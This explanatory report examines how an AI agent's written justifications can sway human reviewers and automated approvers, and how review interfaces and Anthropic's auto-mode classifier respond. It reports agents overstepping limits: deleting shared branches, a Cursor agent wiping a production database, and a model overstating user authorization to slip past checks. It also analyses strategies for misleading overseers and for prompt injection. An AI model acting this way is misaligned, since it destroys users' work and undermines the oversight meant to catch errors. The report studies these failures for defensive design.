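# Persuasion of human overseers by AI-written arguments, and the design of review interfaces

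## What does it mean for an AI to persuade its overseer?

People who build or use AI systems often have to decide whether to accept a system's output, such as an answer, a piece of code or a proposed command. The system usually supplies text explaining or defending that output. The text can tell people something they need to know, but it can also persuade them to approve work that is wrong. This problem is part of scalable oversight, the study of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger AI system. It is also a design problem, because someone has to choose what appears on the reviewer's screen.

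Suppose a developer tells a coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs commands on its own, to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a software project. Some branches exist only on the developer's machine, while remote branches are on a server shared with colleagues. The agent lists the remote branches, selects those whose names match a pattern, and asks permission to delete them. Below the command, it writes that this is safe because the user already approved it.

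Much of this really happened. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an article about the company's coding agent, describes the deletion, which comes from an internal incident log. Anthropic objected that the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only local branches. The reassuring line is closely based on a sentence elsewhere in the article that illustrates the "persuasive rationalizations" an agent could generate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 sometimes got around safety checks in real use by overstating what the user had authorized. This and some related behaviour together made up less than 0.01% of the outputs that the company monitored.

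Before clicking "approve", the person needs to know how old the branches are and who else uses them, which the bare command does not show. The line about approval offers an answer to the question the person is there to decide. In the simplest case, that person is the developer who typed the instruction. Even they may be persuaded by the claim, because after several hours and dozens of prompts they may not remember exactly what they approved, especially if they did approve deleting one local branch that morning.

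In this report, the judge is whoever decides whether to accept an AI's answer or action, and may be a person or another model. A reviewer is a human judge. The judged party is the AI system whose answer or action the judge is evaluating.

### What the AI hands over

The material that reaches a judge comes in several layers, and they differ in how much a reviewer can do with them.

| Layer | In the branch case | What the reviewer can do |
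|---|---|---|
| Action or answer | The delete command | Work out what it would do |
| Checkable evidence | The server's list of branches, with the date of the last change to each | Look at the server |
| Reasoning | Branches with these names belong to finished work, so nobody needs them | Test each step |
| Verdict | The deletion is safe | Believe it or not |
| Stated confidence | The agent is 95% sure | Believe it or not, unless a record of past claims exists |

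The last three layers make up the argument, which is text by the judged party that gives reasons to accept its work. The line about prior approval fits the scheme a little awkwardly. The reviewer can check it against the user's earlier messages, but as written it relies on the reviewer's trust. A reviewer who scrolls up and finds only "clean up old branches" is judging the claim on evidence instead.

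Even the action takes some work to read. If an agent writes a script to a file and then runs the file, the command on the screen is little more than a file name, so the reviewer has to open the script.

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) proposes a strict standard for evidence. A check counts only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the model responds. The paper's example is a conference schedule that supposedly contains no conflicts. If the schedule must satisfy J requirements, and the organizer picks one at random and compares it with fixed records, a schedule with a conflict fails the check with probability at least 1/J. The same arithmetic applies if the agent claims that all 40 branches contain only finished work, and one does not. Opening one branch at random finds the exception with probability 1/40, and opening ten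 different ones finds it with probability 1/4. These odds are modest, but they hold however well the agent writes. If the agent chooses which ten branches to show, the reviewer no longer has a known chance of finding the exception. Questions that only ask for clarification can guide later checks, but the model's replies are not evidence by this standard.

A reviewer can check a model's written reasoning line by line, and a valid derivation supports its conclusion whoever wrote it. Treating the reasoning as a report of how the model reached its answer is much riskier. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that written reasoning can omit factors that biased the answer, so an explanation can be plausible without being faithful to the process behind it. Reviewers also may not read the reasoning. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, reports that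 participants used the reasoning on screen to follow what an agent was doing, but several skipped it or gave up because it was too long or took too much time.

A single statement of 95% confidence is almost impossible to fault, even if the claim is wrong, because a well-calibrated AI would still be wrong about 5% of the time at that confidence level. If thirty out of a hundred such claims turn out to be wrong, the AI is clearly overconfident. Checking stated confidence therefore requires a record of past claims and outcomes, which a reviewer looking at a single prompt seldom has.

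### Where people review AI work

Much human review happens during training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Raters compare the model's outputs, a second model called the reward model learns to predict their preferences, and training then adjusts the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Anthropic, for instance, has crowd workers choose between outputs and carry out safety evaluations.

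One mistaken rating among many thousands does very little harm, but a mistake that raters make consistently does a lot, because the reward model learns it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes whether an output is correct, whether a rater with limited time approves it, and what score the reward model gives it. Training optimizes the score. If rhetoric sways raters, the reward model may learn to reward it, and the model in training may learn to produce it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes a more mundane case, in which tired raters fall back on the rule that longer answers are better and the reward model learns the same rule.

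People also approve the actions of agents at work, as in the branch case. In Manual mode, Claude Code stops and asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that an automated approver, which sees the agent's actions but not its prose, now handles these approvals by default on several plans. The article still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

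Errors at this point take effect immediately. In April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running an Anthropic model, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small maker of car rental software. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports the founder's account that one call to the cloud provider also removed the backups, and that customers lost reservations. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* adds that the most recent restore point was months old and that the system asked for no confirmation. Nobody approved the deletion, so it wasn't a reviewer's mistake, but it shows the kind of loss a reviewer is there to prevent. By contrast, refusing a harmless command usually leads to a delay and another attempt.

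Reading the agent's code afterwards does not replace this check, because the new code does not show that a branch was deleted. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers' habits, recommends that teams treat code review and action approval as separate checks, and reports that only 20% of developers logged or audited what their agents did. Some oversight also happens before any prompt appears. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), which draws on interviews with 17 experienced developers, found that they worked to prevent problems as well as to catch them. In the branch case, adding "local only" to the instruction might have prevented the problem.

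Finally, evaluators examine a model before its developer releases it. At Anthropic, outside testers' findings contribute to risk assessments and launch decisions. Wrongly approving a model can expose every user to a flaw at once, while wrongly refusing one holds back a sound model or adds unnecessary safeguards. An evaluator who asks a model why it behaved oddly in a test and accepts its explanation is in much the same position as the developer looking at the branches.

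### Two kinds of error

A reviewer makes a false approval by accepting wrong or harmful work, and a false rejection by refusing correct or harmless work. In the following invented example, a reviewer handles 100 requests from an agent.

| | Reviewer approves | Reviewer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 90 harmless requests | 85 | 5 (false rejections) |
| 10 harmful requests | 4 (false approvals) | 6 |

The reviewer got 91 of 100 decisions right, but approving every request would have gotten 90 right. The separate error rates are more informative. The reviewer approved 4 of the 10 harmful requests (40%) and refused 5 of the 90 harmless ones (about 6%).

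Now suppose the agent adds a reassuring line to every request, and the reviewer approves three more of the harmless requests and two more of the harmful ones. The number of correct decisions rises to 92, so by that measure the arguments have helped, but false approvals have also risen from four to six. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much harm each kind of error does. It may be acceptable for routine file edits, but probably not for deletions on a shared server.

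The sources use opposite statistical terms for a false approval. Anthropic uses "false negative" for a dangerous action that its automated approver lets through, because the approver is checking for danger and missed it. Wen and colleagues use "false positive" for a wrong answer that a person accepts, because their evaluators are checking for correctness. Zhang and colleagues avoid the confusion by using "false acceptance".

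### Persuasion without deceit

An AI persuades its overseer when its argument makes the overseer more likely to approve its work. This may be harmless if the work is right, but the argument can also make the overseer more likely to approve work that is wrong, even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone.

Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. It may be overeager and do more than the user would allow in trying to help. It may make an honest mistake, such as taking a shared branch for its own. It may be hijacked by instructions that someone planted in a file or web page, which is called prompt injection. Or the model may be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own, which the company said it did not then see in practice. An agent that has mistaken shared branches for its own will write that deleting them is safe, but so would an agent trying to destroy a colleague's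 work, and a reviewer who sees only that sentence can't tell which agent wrote it. The well-meaning agent can be tricky to catch, since its reasoning contains nothing hostile and looks like ordinary problem-solving.

Wen and colleagues call misleading behaviour "U-Sophistry" when it emerges from standard RLHF without developers intending it. The "U" (for "unintended") refers to the developers' intentions, and the definition does not require the model to have any. Shah and colleagues warn of over-reliance, where reviewers follow an AI's advice even when it is wrong. A rater who is given a ready-made answer with a persuasive explanation might come to defer to the AI every time, and would then add very little to the review.

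Intent still affects how an agent responds to correction. A mistaken agent may well drop its claim when someone shows it the list of branches, but a deceptive one has a reason to look for a more convincing claim.

### Consultancy and debate

Researchers often study these questions using a set-up called consultancy. One AI or person, the consultant, argues for one answer, the judge may ask questions, and nobody argues the other side. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) introduced consultancy as a baseline, and experimenters commonly assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. In open consultancy, a variant that appears in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), the consultant chooses which answer to defend.

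Zhang and colleagues point out that ordinary review has the same structure as consultancy, in that one model defends one answer to one person. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes consultancy as a simplified version of oversight in RLHF. The analogy is weaker where the consultant is assigned a position. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) argues that assigned positions can make consultancy look worse than it is, since the consultant may have to defend an answer it would never have given.

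In debate, two parties argue for opposing answers and the judge decides between them. Each is meant to expose flaws in the other's case that the judge would have missed. Shah and colleagues say this works only if avoiding getting caught in a lie is harder than refuting one. Some researchers also use "debate" for a different method, in which a group of models discusses a question and takes a majority vote. In the branch case, a second model would argue against the deletion, perhaps by pointing to a branch that a colleague had changed the day before. The developer could then check that branch on the server.

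## Why might a judge decide better without hearing the party it judges?

Adding an opponent is one way to deal with a one-sided argument. A simpler way is to withhold the argument, so that the judge sees the action and the evidence but none of the AI's reasons for accepting them. A mathematical proof supports the objection that a judge with more information should be able to do at least as well as a judge with less, so the case for withholding the argument depends on situations where the proof does not apply.

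### The case for reading everything

In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that a coherent agent always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it, according to *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024). A coherent agent holds consistent probabilities, revises them by Bayes's rule (the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence) and picks the option with the highest expected value. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had reached the result earlier in an unpublished note, and Janina Hosiasson anticipated the argument in a 1931 paper.

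The idea is simple. A judge who decides without looking has to choose one option for every case. A judge who looks first can choose different options after different findings, and can always fall back on the option they would have chosen anyway. Looking is therefore worth at least as much as not looking, and it is worth more if some possible finding would change the decision. If *a* stands for the options, *e* for the possible findings and EU for expected value, then

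Σ P(e) · max EU(a | e) ≥ max Σ P(e) · EU(a | e)

where the sums run over *e* and each maximum is over *a*. The left side is the value of looking first, and the right side is the value of deciding now.

Suppose 10 of every 100 actions an agent proposes are harmful, and a reviewer approves an action only if the chance of harm is below 5%. That cutoff makes sense if each false approval is a loss of 19 units and each false rejection a loss of one. With no other information, the reviewer faces a 10% chance of harm on every action, so they reject all 100 and lose 90 units on the harmless ones. Approving all 100 would lose 190 units.

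Now the agent attaches a justification to each request. The justification is good for 90% of the harmless actions but only 30% of the harmful ones. The reviewer therefore sees 84 good justifications, 81 for harmless actions and 3 for harmful ones. The chance of harm in those cases is 3/84, or about 3.6%, so the reviewer approves them. The reviewer refuses the other 16 requests, 9 of which are harmless. The total loss is 3 × 19 + 9 = 66 units, which is 24 less than without the justifications.

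Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended Good's result to people who update on uncertain information, so it still applies when a judge is unsure what the evidence shows. Schurz (2024), in *The Principle of Total Evidence*, used Good's proof to defend the rule that people should base their beliefs on all the evidence they have. Anyone who wants to hide an AI's argument from its judge therefore has to explain either how the judge falls short of Good's ideal or why the argument isn't worth the time and effort of reading it.

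*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a philosopher's blog post, calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false" and examines the proof's assumptions. One is that looking at the evidence does not change the thing the judge is deciding about. This is doubtful for AI systems, because training can push a model towards whatever text its judges reward.

### When the reviewer has the wrong odds

The reviewer saved 24 units by knowing how often harmful actions come with a good justification, which few real reviewers know. Suppose the agent actually writes a good justification 90% of the time, whether or not the action is harmful. The justification then gives no information about harm, so the chance of harm stays at 10% and the right decision is still to refuse.

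A reviewer who believes the 30% figure will do the same calculation as before, and that figure will be the only error in it. To the reviewer, the chance that an action is harmful and has a good justification seems to be 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, and the chance that it is harmless and has a good justification seems to be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The estimated chance of harm is 0.03/(0.03 + 0.81), again about 3.6%, so the reviewer approves the action.

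| Per 100 requests | False approvals | False rejections | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything without reading | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Approve on a good justification, if 30% of harmful actions have one | 3 | 9 | 66 |
| Approve on a good justification, if 90% of harmful actions have one | 9 | 9 | 180 |

The misled reviewer expects to lose 66 units and actually loses 180, twice the cost of never reading a word.

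A reviewer can easily misjudge how likely an agent is to produce a convincing justification for a harmful action. Suppose each attempt has a 30% chance of being convincing, and the agent drafts seven independent versions and shows the best one. The chance that at least one is convincing is 1 − 0.7⁷, or about 92%. The reviewer sees only the version the agent chose and can't tell how many it discarded.

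Good's proof also assumes that considering evidence uses no resources, but reading takes time. In the earlier branch example, opening ten of the 40 branches at random gave a 25% chance of finding the exception. If reading the agent's explanation takes as long as opening four branches, the judge can open only six, and the chance falls to 15%. The explanation may still be worth reading, but only if it helps the judge more than four random checks would.

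Finally, a person may know that a text is worthless and still find an action more reasonable after reading the text's justification for it, whereas an ideal Bayesian would give the text no weight. Courts have long dealt with this problem, but two results from economics, discussed first, help to separate it from the question of who chooses the evidence.

### Relying on an interested party

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examined the common view that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts. In the paper's model, the parties supply verifiable information, so they can withhold facts but cannot invent them. The paper found that a sophisticated, well-informed judge may not need competition, because such a judge can draw the right conclusion from a party's silence.

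Suppose the agent can choose how many of the 40 branches to show last-change dates for, and the developer assumes the worst about any branch it leaves out. If all 40 are idle, the agent should show all 40 dates. If only 39 are idle, it does best to show those 39, but the developer will infer that the last branch is not idle, so the agent gains nothing by hiding a bad fact. Milgrom worked on this sort of inference in *Good News and Bad News* (1981) and returned to it in *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008), where one example is a furnace salesman with a chart showing that a particular model has a lower lifetime cost. A sceptical buyer wonders which models and which costs are missing from the chart.

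A judge can learn from what a party leaves out only if the judge knows what the party could have included. The developer has to know that there are 40 branches and that the server records dates. If an automated build also depends on one of the branches and the developer has never heard of the build, the developer won't find it suspicious that the agent's message omits it. The judge also has to know what the party wants. A human seller usually wants the sale, but an agent that doesn't mention the build may not have found it, so a judge who treats every omission as concealment will make false rejections.

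Milgrom and Roberts found that competition is not generally enough when judges are unsophisticated or poorly informed. For example, two agents that both want to finish the task might both skip the awkward branch. Competition can make up for the judge's weaknesses if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because one of them gains by pointing to what the other left out. Experiments with opposing AI arguments test this idea, though in most of them the debaters can also make claims the judge cannot verify. When parties can misreport with some downside to themselves, even two equally informed opponents may leave a judge only partly informed.

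When a reviewer hears from a single AI advocate, claims that point to a checkable record are worth keeping, and any gaps in the record that the reviewer knows about should count against the action. A claim like "This is safe" isn't worth keeping, because an agent can write it above any command.

### The prosecutor who never lies

Verifying a persuader's claims still leaves a problem. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked whether someone can sway a fully rational judge who knows exactly what the persuader is doing. In their main example, a prosecutor wants a conviction in every case, while the judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both agree that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but must report the full result honestly.

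Suppose 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty. With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone, since each defendant is probably innocent. A perfect investigation would lead to 30 convictions. The prosecutor gets more convictions from a less accurate investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A defendant with an incriminating result is then as likely to be guilty as innocent, and an indifferent judge is assumed in the model to do what the prosecutor prefers. The judge therefore convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, knowing that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

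The judge has gained nothing from this evidence. Acquitting everyone would have been right in 70 cases out of 100. With the investigation, the judge correctly convicts 30 people and correctly acquits 40, which is also 70.

An agent that chooses its own tests can do the same to the reviewer with the 5% cutoff. Its best plan is a test suite that passes all 90 harmless actions and 9 in 19 of the harmful ones. About 4.7 harmful actions then pass, so an action that passes has a 5% chance of being harmful. If the reviewer approves actions at exactly the cutoff, almost 95 requests out of 100 are approved. The resulting loss is 4.7 × 19, or about 90 units, the same as from refusing every request unread.

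This is consistent with Good's theorem, since the rational reviewer is never worse off for looking. The example is a weak argument for withholding information and a stronger one for not letting the agent choose the tests. A test suite that catches every harmful action would cut the reviewer's loss to zero. The reviewer in the example also has no margin for error in estimating how many harmful actions pass. If 60% pass and the reviewer still thinks the figure is 47%, the loss rises to 114 units.

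Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender cannot hide or distort a result once it comes in. An agent that reruns an unreliable test until it passes, and reports only the pass, violates that assumption. The honest prosecutor is therefore close to the best advocate a judge can face when the advocate controls the evidence.

How much a persuader reveals also depends on its payoff. The prosecutor gains nothing by raising the judge's belief in guilt from 10% to 40% but gets the full payoff at 50%, so the best strategy is to mix innocent people in with the guilty until the average probability of guilt just reaches 50%. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that full disclosure is the persuader's best policy when its payoff is convex in the judge's beliefs, which means that spreading those beliefs towards the extremes never lowers the persuader's average payoff. *Bayesian persuasion*, a post by an economist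 on the forum LessWrong, applies the model to persuasive AI. It highlights this dependence on the shape of the payoff and suggests that developers might reward an AI in a way that makes candour its best policy. This seems very hard to do. One objection in the forum discussion is that the model needs a defined set of possible states of the world, which nobody could provide in most cases. An AI might also change a person's beliefs by means other than evidence, which the model does not cover.

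Language models can already play the sender to some extent. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) tested whether one model could shift another's stance on claims taken from debate sites and earlier persuasion studies. Stronger senders such as DeepSeek-R1 produced larger shifts. Reinforcement learning brought a small model, with about 3 billion parameters, to a level comparable with much larger ones, and the improvement carried over to receivers it had not trained against. The receivers were all models, and the 45 human participants only rated whether a receiver's changes of stance looked reasonable. The claims were also matters of opinion, so the experiment shows that models can learn to shift a receiver's stance but does not measure how often a human reviewer would approve wrong work as a result.

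### What courts do about one-sided contact

Courts have the same problem with lawyers and litigants, so they restrict *ex parte* communications, which reach the judge without the other side present. Under the *Code of Conduct for United States Judges*, judges should not initiate, permit or consider such communications about a pending case, with limited exceptions. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Rule 2.9 Ex parte communications* (2015) allows them for scheduling, administrative matters and emergencies if they do not address the substance of the case. By that standard, an agent could tell a reviewer that a command is waiting or that a server is about to run out of space, but could not add privately that the command is safe.

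Sometimes the messages reach the judge anyway. *Judicial Ex Parte Communication Laws and Policies* (2017) describes how partisan emails flooded the judges of a US federal appeals court during a case about a presidential executive order. The court's IT staff built a filter to block them, but a filter works only on messages the judge has not yet read. For the emails that had already got through, the best the court could do was have the clerk notify all the parties.

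The usual alternative is to tell people to ignore what they have heard. *Brain Lessons Limiting Instructions* (2025) describes a meta-analysis of 48 studies, with 8,474 participants, which found that inadmissible evidence still had a small but robust effect on verdicts after a judge told jurors to disregard it. When the evidence favoured the prosecution, the instruction worked less well if the judge gave no reason for it, or if the reason was that the evidence was obtained illegally.

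### Can judges ignore what they have read?

Professional judges might do better than jurors, since they know the rules and have practice in applying them. Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005), in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, tested this with 265 sitting judges at five judicial conferences. Each judge decided several invented cases. For each case, some judges read a version with information that the law told them to disregard, and others read a version without it. In several cases the judges first ruled on whether the information was admissible. For those cases, the last column of the table covers only the judges who excluded it.

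| Information to disregard | Decision | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement demand of $175,000 | Mean damages | $1,396,000 | $612,000 |
| Settlement demand of $10 million | Mean damages | $808,000 | $2,210,000 |
| Plaintiff's private talk with a lawyer | Found for plaintiff | 55.6% | 29.2% |
| Complainant's sexual history | Convicted | 49.1% | 20.0% |
| Plaintiff's old fraud convictions | Mean damages | $778,000 | $685,000 |
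| Facts the prosecution had promised not to use | Mean sentence | 78 months | 85.9 months |
| What a police search turned up | Found the search justified | 23.9% | 27.7% |
| Confession after police denied a lawyer | Convicted | 17.7% | 20.7% |

The first six rows cover five scenarios, because the settlement case had two versions. The information influenced the judges in all five, although the result for the old convictions was only marginally significant. In the last two rows, the differences were small enough to be due to chance, and the samples were fairly small. The search experiment had an 87% chance of detecting a difference of 30 percentage points but only about a 20% chance of detecting one of 10.

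It is not clear why the judges resisted in those two cases. Wistrich and colleagues doubt that judges take constitutional rules more seriously than other rules. They note that higher courts are more likely to review such decisions, but say this explanation needs more data. They also consider whether judges could have ignored the information but chose not to, perhaps to reach a result they thought just. That might explain the acquittals in the sexual assault case, but it does not explain the settlement case very well, because a low demand pulled awards down and a high demand pushed them up on the same facts.

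Disregarding information is hard for several psychological reasons. People may not want to do it, especially if nobody tells them why they should. Trying to suppress a thought can also keep it in mind. In a well-known experiment, students told not to think of a white bear reported thinking of it more than once a minute. Information also changes how people read whatever comes next. Wistrich and colleagues reproduce a baffling paragraph about sorting things into piles, which makes sense once the reader learns that its title is "washing clothes". Nobody can then read it the old way again. A list of branch names might similarly look different after the agent has called them "stale".

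A review of earlier studies concluded that people are better at disregarding information when they don't need it for a sound decision, when it isn't vivid or emotional, and when they aren't under heavy mental load. A developer on the fortieth prompt of the day is under heavy mental load. A reason to doubt the information's credibility helped most. Telling a reviewer that the agent wrote seven justifications and showed the best one might therefore work better than telling the reviewer to ignore the justification.

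### Where the comparison with courts breaks down

These experiments show that judges often fail to disregard information, but not that the information made them less accurate. In one case it probably made them more accurate. The plaintiff admits, in a recorded talk with a lawyer, that he never asked for the film credit he is suing over. Judges who heard the recording and then found against him were, if anything, closer to the truth. Courts exclude such recordings so that people can speak freely to their lawyers, even if some decisions are less accurate as a result. A reviewer of AI work has no such policy to protect, so all that matters is whether the text leads to better decisions. The settlement demand is the closest match to an AI's argument because, rather like an agent's claim to be 95% sure, it is a number chosen by a party with an interest in the result.

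A larger difference is that courts normally let the accused speak. The paragraph of the *Code of Conduct for United States Judges* that restricts one-sided contact also gives every party the "full right to be heard". The lawyers on each side speak in front of an opponent who knows the case and has a strong reason to object. Legal practice therefore supports adding an opponent at least as much as it supports removing the AI's text. It is, however, an argument against the ordinary approval prompt, where the agent addresses the reviewer unopposed.

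Courts can also have one person filter what another hears. In a jury trial, the judge hears disputed material first and can keep it from the jury. A judge sitting alone has to hear the material to exclude it, which is one reason Wistrich and colleagues recommend jury trials over trials by a judge. They also propose splitting the work between judges, so that whoever supervises settlement talks does not later decide the case. The drawback is that two people have to learn the facts. Similarly, when reviewing an AI agent, one person or model could read the agent's explanation and follow up its leads, while another decides based on the resulting evidence.

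### When withholding should help, and when it should hurt

In the worked example, approving actions that come with a good justification is better than refusing everything, as long as fewer than about 43% of harmful actions come with one. If a false approval is 99 times as bad as a false rejection, as it might be for a production database, the limit falls to about 8%. Withholding the agent's justification from the judge therefore makes the most sense for high-stakes actions, and for agents that can argue as convincingly for a bad action as for a good one. It also makes more sense when the remaining evidence is enough to decide on, as the server's list of branches may be.

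Whether hiding the agent's text helps also depends on which way the reviewer already leans. The prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow gains from persuasion only because the judge would otherwise acquit. If a reviewer is inclined to refuse, the agent's text can change the outcome only by producing an approval. If the reviewer is inclined to approve, the text can change the outcome only by revealing a problem, such as "the user did not mention remote branches, but deleting them will tidy things up". Hiding the text in that case removes a warning without protecting the reviewer from anything. A sensible rule would be to let the text count against an action but never for it. People may find that rule hard to follow, given how the judges did, but a separate reader could apply it by passing on only the warnings.

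Withholding the agent's argument should lead to worse decisions when the agent knows something that the reviewer needs and cannot find elsewhere. Suppose an agent proposes a command that deletes a folder of log files because the disk is full and the service is about to crash. Without that reason, the command looks destructive, and a careful reviewer will refuse it. The agent could supply the disk reading instead of the argument, but someone has to know that the disk is relevant. Withholding also does harm when the reviewer could check the reasoning itself, as with a mathematical derivation, because checking it might have exposed a wrong answer.

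This argument assumes that a reviewer who sees no justification will refuse the request. A tired developer who sees a cryptic command with no explanation may well click "approve" instead. In the worked example, a reviewer who approves everything loses 190 units per 100 requests, slightly more than the 180 lost by the reviewer who trusted a worthless justification.

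## What happened when an automated approver was shown only an agent's actions?

In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode for Claude Code, in which a second model, called the classifier, approves or blocks the agent's actions in the user's place. The classifier never reads the agent's reasons for acting, so auto mode applies the idea of withholding the argument from the judge. Anthropic built it mainly for people who would otherwise switch off permission prompts. Users accepted 93% of those prompts. Anthropic also published auto mode's error rates and some of the designs it had rejected.

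### What the classifier receives

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. A tool call is an instruction from the agent to other software, such as a shell command or a request for a web page. Claude Code removes the agent's messages, the short descriptions it attaches to tool calls, and the tool outputs, which are what the other software sends back. In the branch example, the classifier would receive "clean up old branches" and the delete command, but not the server's list of branches or the claim that the user had already approved the deletion.

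Anthropic removes the agent's messages so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. It wants the classifier to "judge what the agent did, not what the agent said". Anthropic gives no separate reason for removing the descriptions, but the agent writes those too, and it can make much the same claim with a label like "remove stale branches" as with a full sentence.

Removing tool outputs is meant to guard against prompt injection. Suppose a file contains planted instructions to send the project's passwords to an outside address, and the agent obeys. The classifier isn't shown the file, but it is shown the agent sending passwords to an address the user never mentioned, which is enough to block the action. Anthropic says the classifier rarely needs the outputs anyway.

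The classifier must judge the real effect of an action, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier judges the contents of the script. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. For example, "Clean up my branches" does not authorize a mass deletion, and the classifier treats "can we fix this?" as a question rather than an instruction. After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route, so a false rejection usually leads to only one retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system escalates to the human.

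This filtering depends on knowing who wrote each piece of text, which gets harder when one agent delegates work to another. The second agent receives the first agent's instruction where a user's message would usually be, so the instruction looks like authorization from the user. The classifier therefore checks the instruction when the first agent delegates the work, while it can still be recognized as an agent's choice.

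### The designs Anthropic rejected

Anthropic tested the classifier with more text and with less. The classifier performed worse on a set of overeager actions when it also saw the agent's messages and the tool results. Anthropic suspects that a shorter transcript is easier to read and gives the agent less opportunity to frame the decision.

Only the second of these two explanations involves persuasion. The post gives no figures for the comparison. It also reports the effect of the messages and the tool results together, so the damage could have come from the agent's reassurances or from pages of irrelevant program output. Testing the messages alone, and then unrelated text of the same length, would help to separate the two explanations. The result is a decent reason to keep this text away from this classifier, but only weak evidence that the agent's arguments misled it.

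The classifier gave the fewest false approvals when it was shown only tool calls. However, it also blocked actions that users had clearly asked for, because a requested deletion looks much like an unrequested one if the user's messages are hidden. Anthropic gives no figures here either. To avoid this problem, the version it released also shows the classifier what the user wrote, so it is not quite an actions-only design.

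### Two stages and 52 cases

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a one-word answer and has instructions to err towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reviews the same material and reasons about it before deciding.

| | False rejections, 10,000 real calls | False approvals, 52 real overeager actions | False approvals, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
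| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only overturn blocks, so it reduces false rejections but increases false approvals. Among the 10,000 real calls, made by Anthropic employees, it cut wrongly blocked actions from about 850 to 40. It also approved about five of the 52 overeager actions that the first stage had caught.

To see why Anthropic accepted this, suppose that 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous. The first stage alone would stop about nine of them and raise roughly 850 false alarms. Both stages together would stop about eight and raise 40 false alarms. Missing one more dangerous action to avoid hundreds of false alarms is worthwhile for most coding work, but it could be a mistake if that action deletes a production database.

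The 17% figure is also quite uncertain, since it comes from about nine misses in 52 cases (95% confidence interval roughly 9% to 30%). The interval for the synthetic leaks is much narrower (about 4% to 7%), but those cases cover only one kind of harm and did not arise in real work.

The interval does not account for how Anthropic found the 52 cases, which came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The set therefore leaves out any dangerous action that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the first stage and compare designs, which tends to make a system look better than it would on new cases.

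### Missing facts and misread consent

Without tool outputs, the classifier can't check where the agent got a detail. In one incident from Anthropic's log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it. If the agent's command names "job abc123" and the user never did, the classifier can't distinguish a name the agent found in a search from one it made up. Anthropic accepted this limitation in exchange for protection against prompt injection.

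Anthropic's current documentation describes two cases of the same gap. In the first, the agent can check whether a code repository is public, but the classifier sees only the command and not the result, so the user may have to state the answer. In the second, the classifier blocks a deletion because the command refers to its target by a variable whose value the classifier can't see. The agent can fix this by writing out the full path. Writing out the path seems a good way to handle missing information, because it puts the relevant fact in the action itself and the agent doesn't have to vouch for it.

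In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent force-pushes, which overwrites the branch's history on the server. The user asked for a cleanup but never mentioned overwriting anything. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier counted that approval as covering the new one. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

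The classifier can make these mistakes without being persuaded by the agent. Even if it never sees the agent's line "the user already approved it", it can reach the same conclusion from the user's own messages. Hiding the agent's argument removes one source of error, but the classifier still has to work out what a vague request allows.

The classifier seems to do worst on vague requests. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests in which the user's goal was clear but the exact target, extent or risk was not. Auto mode as a whole let through 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped. The classifier approved 70.3% of the unauthorized actions it judged and blocked 31.9% of the authorized ones. Ji and colleagues do not think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately made every request ambiguous.

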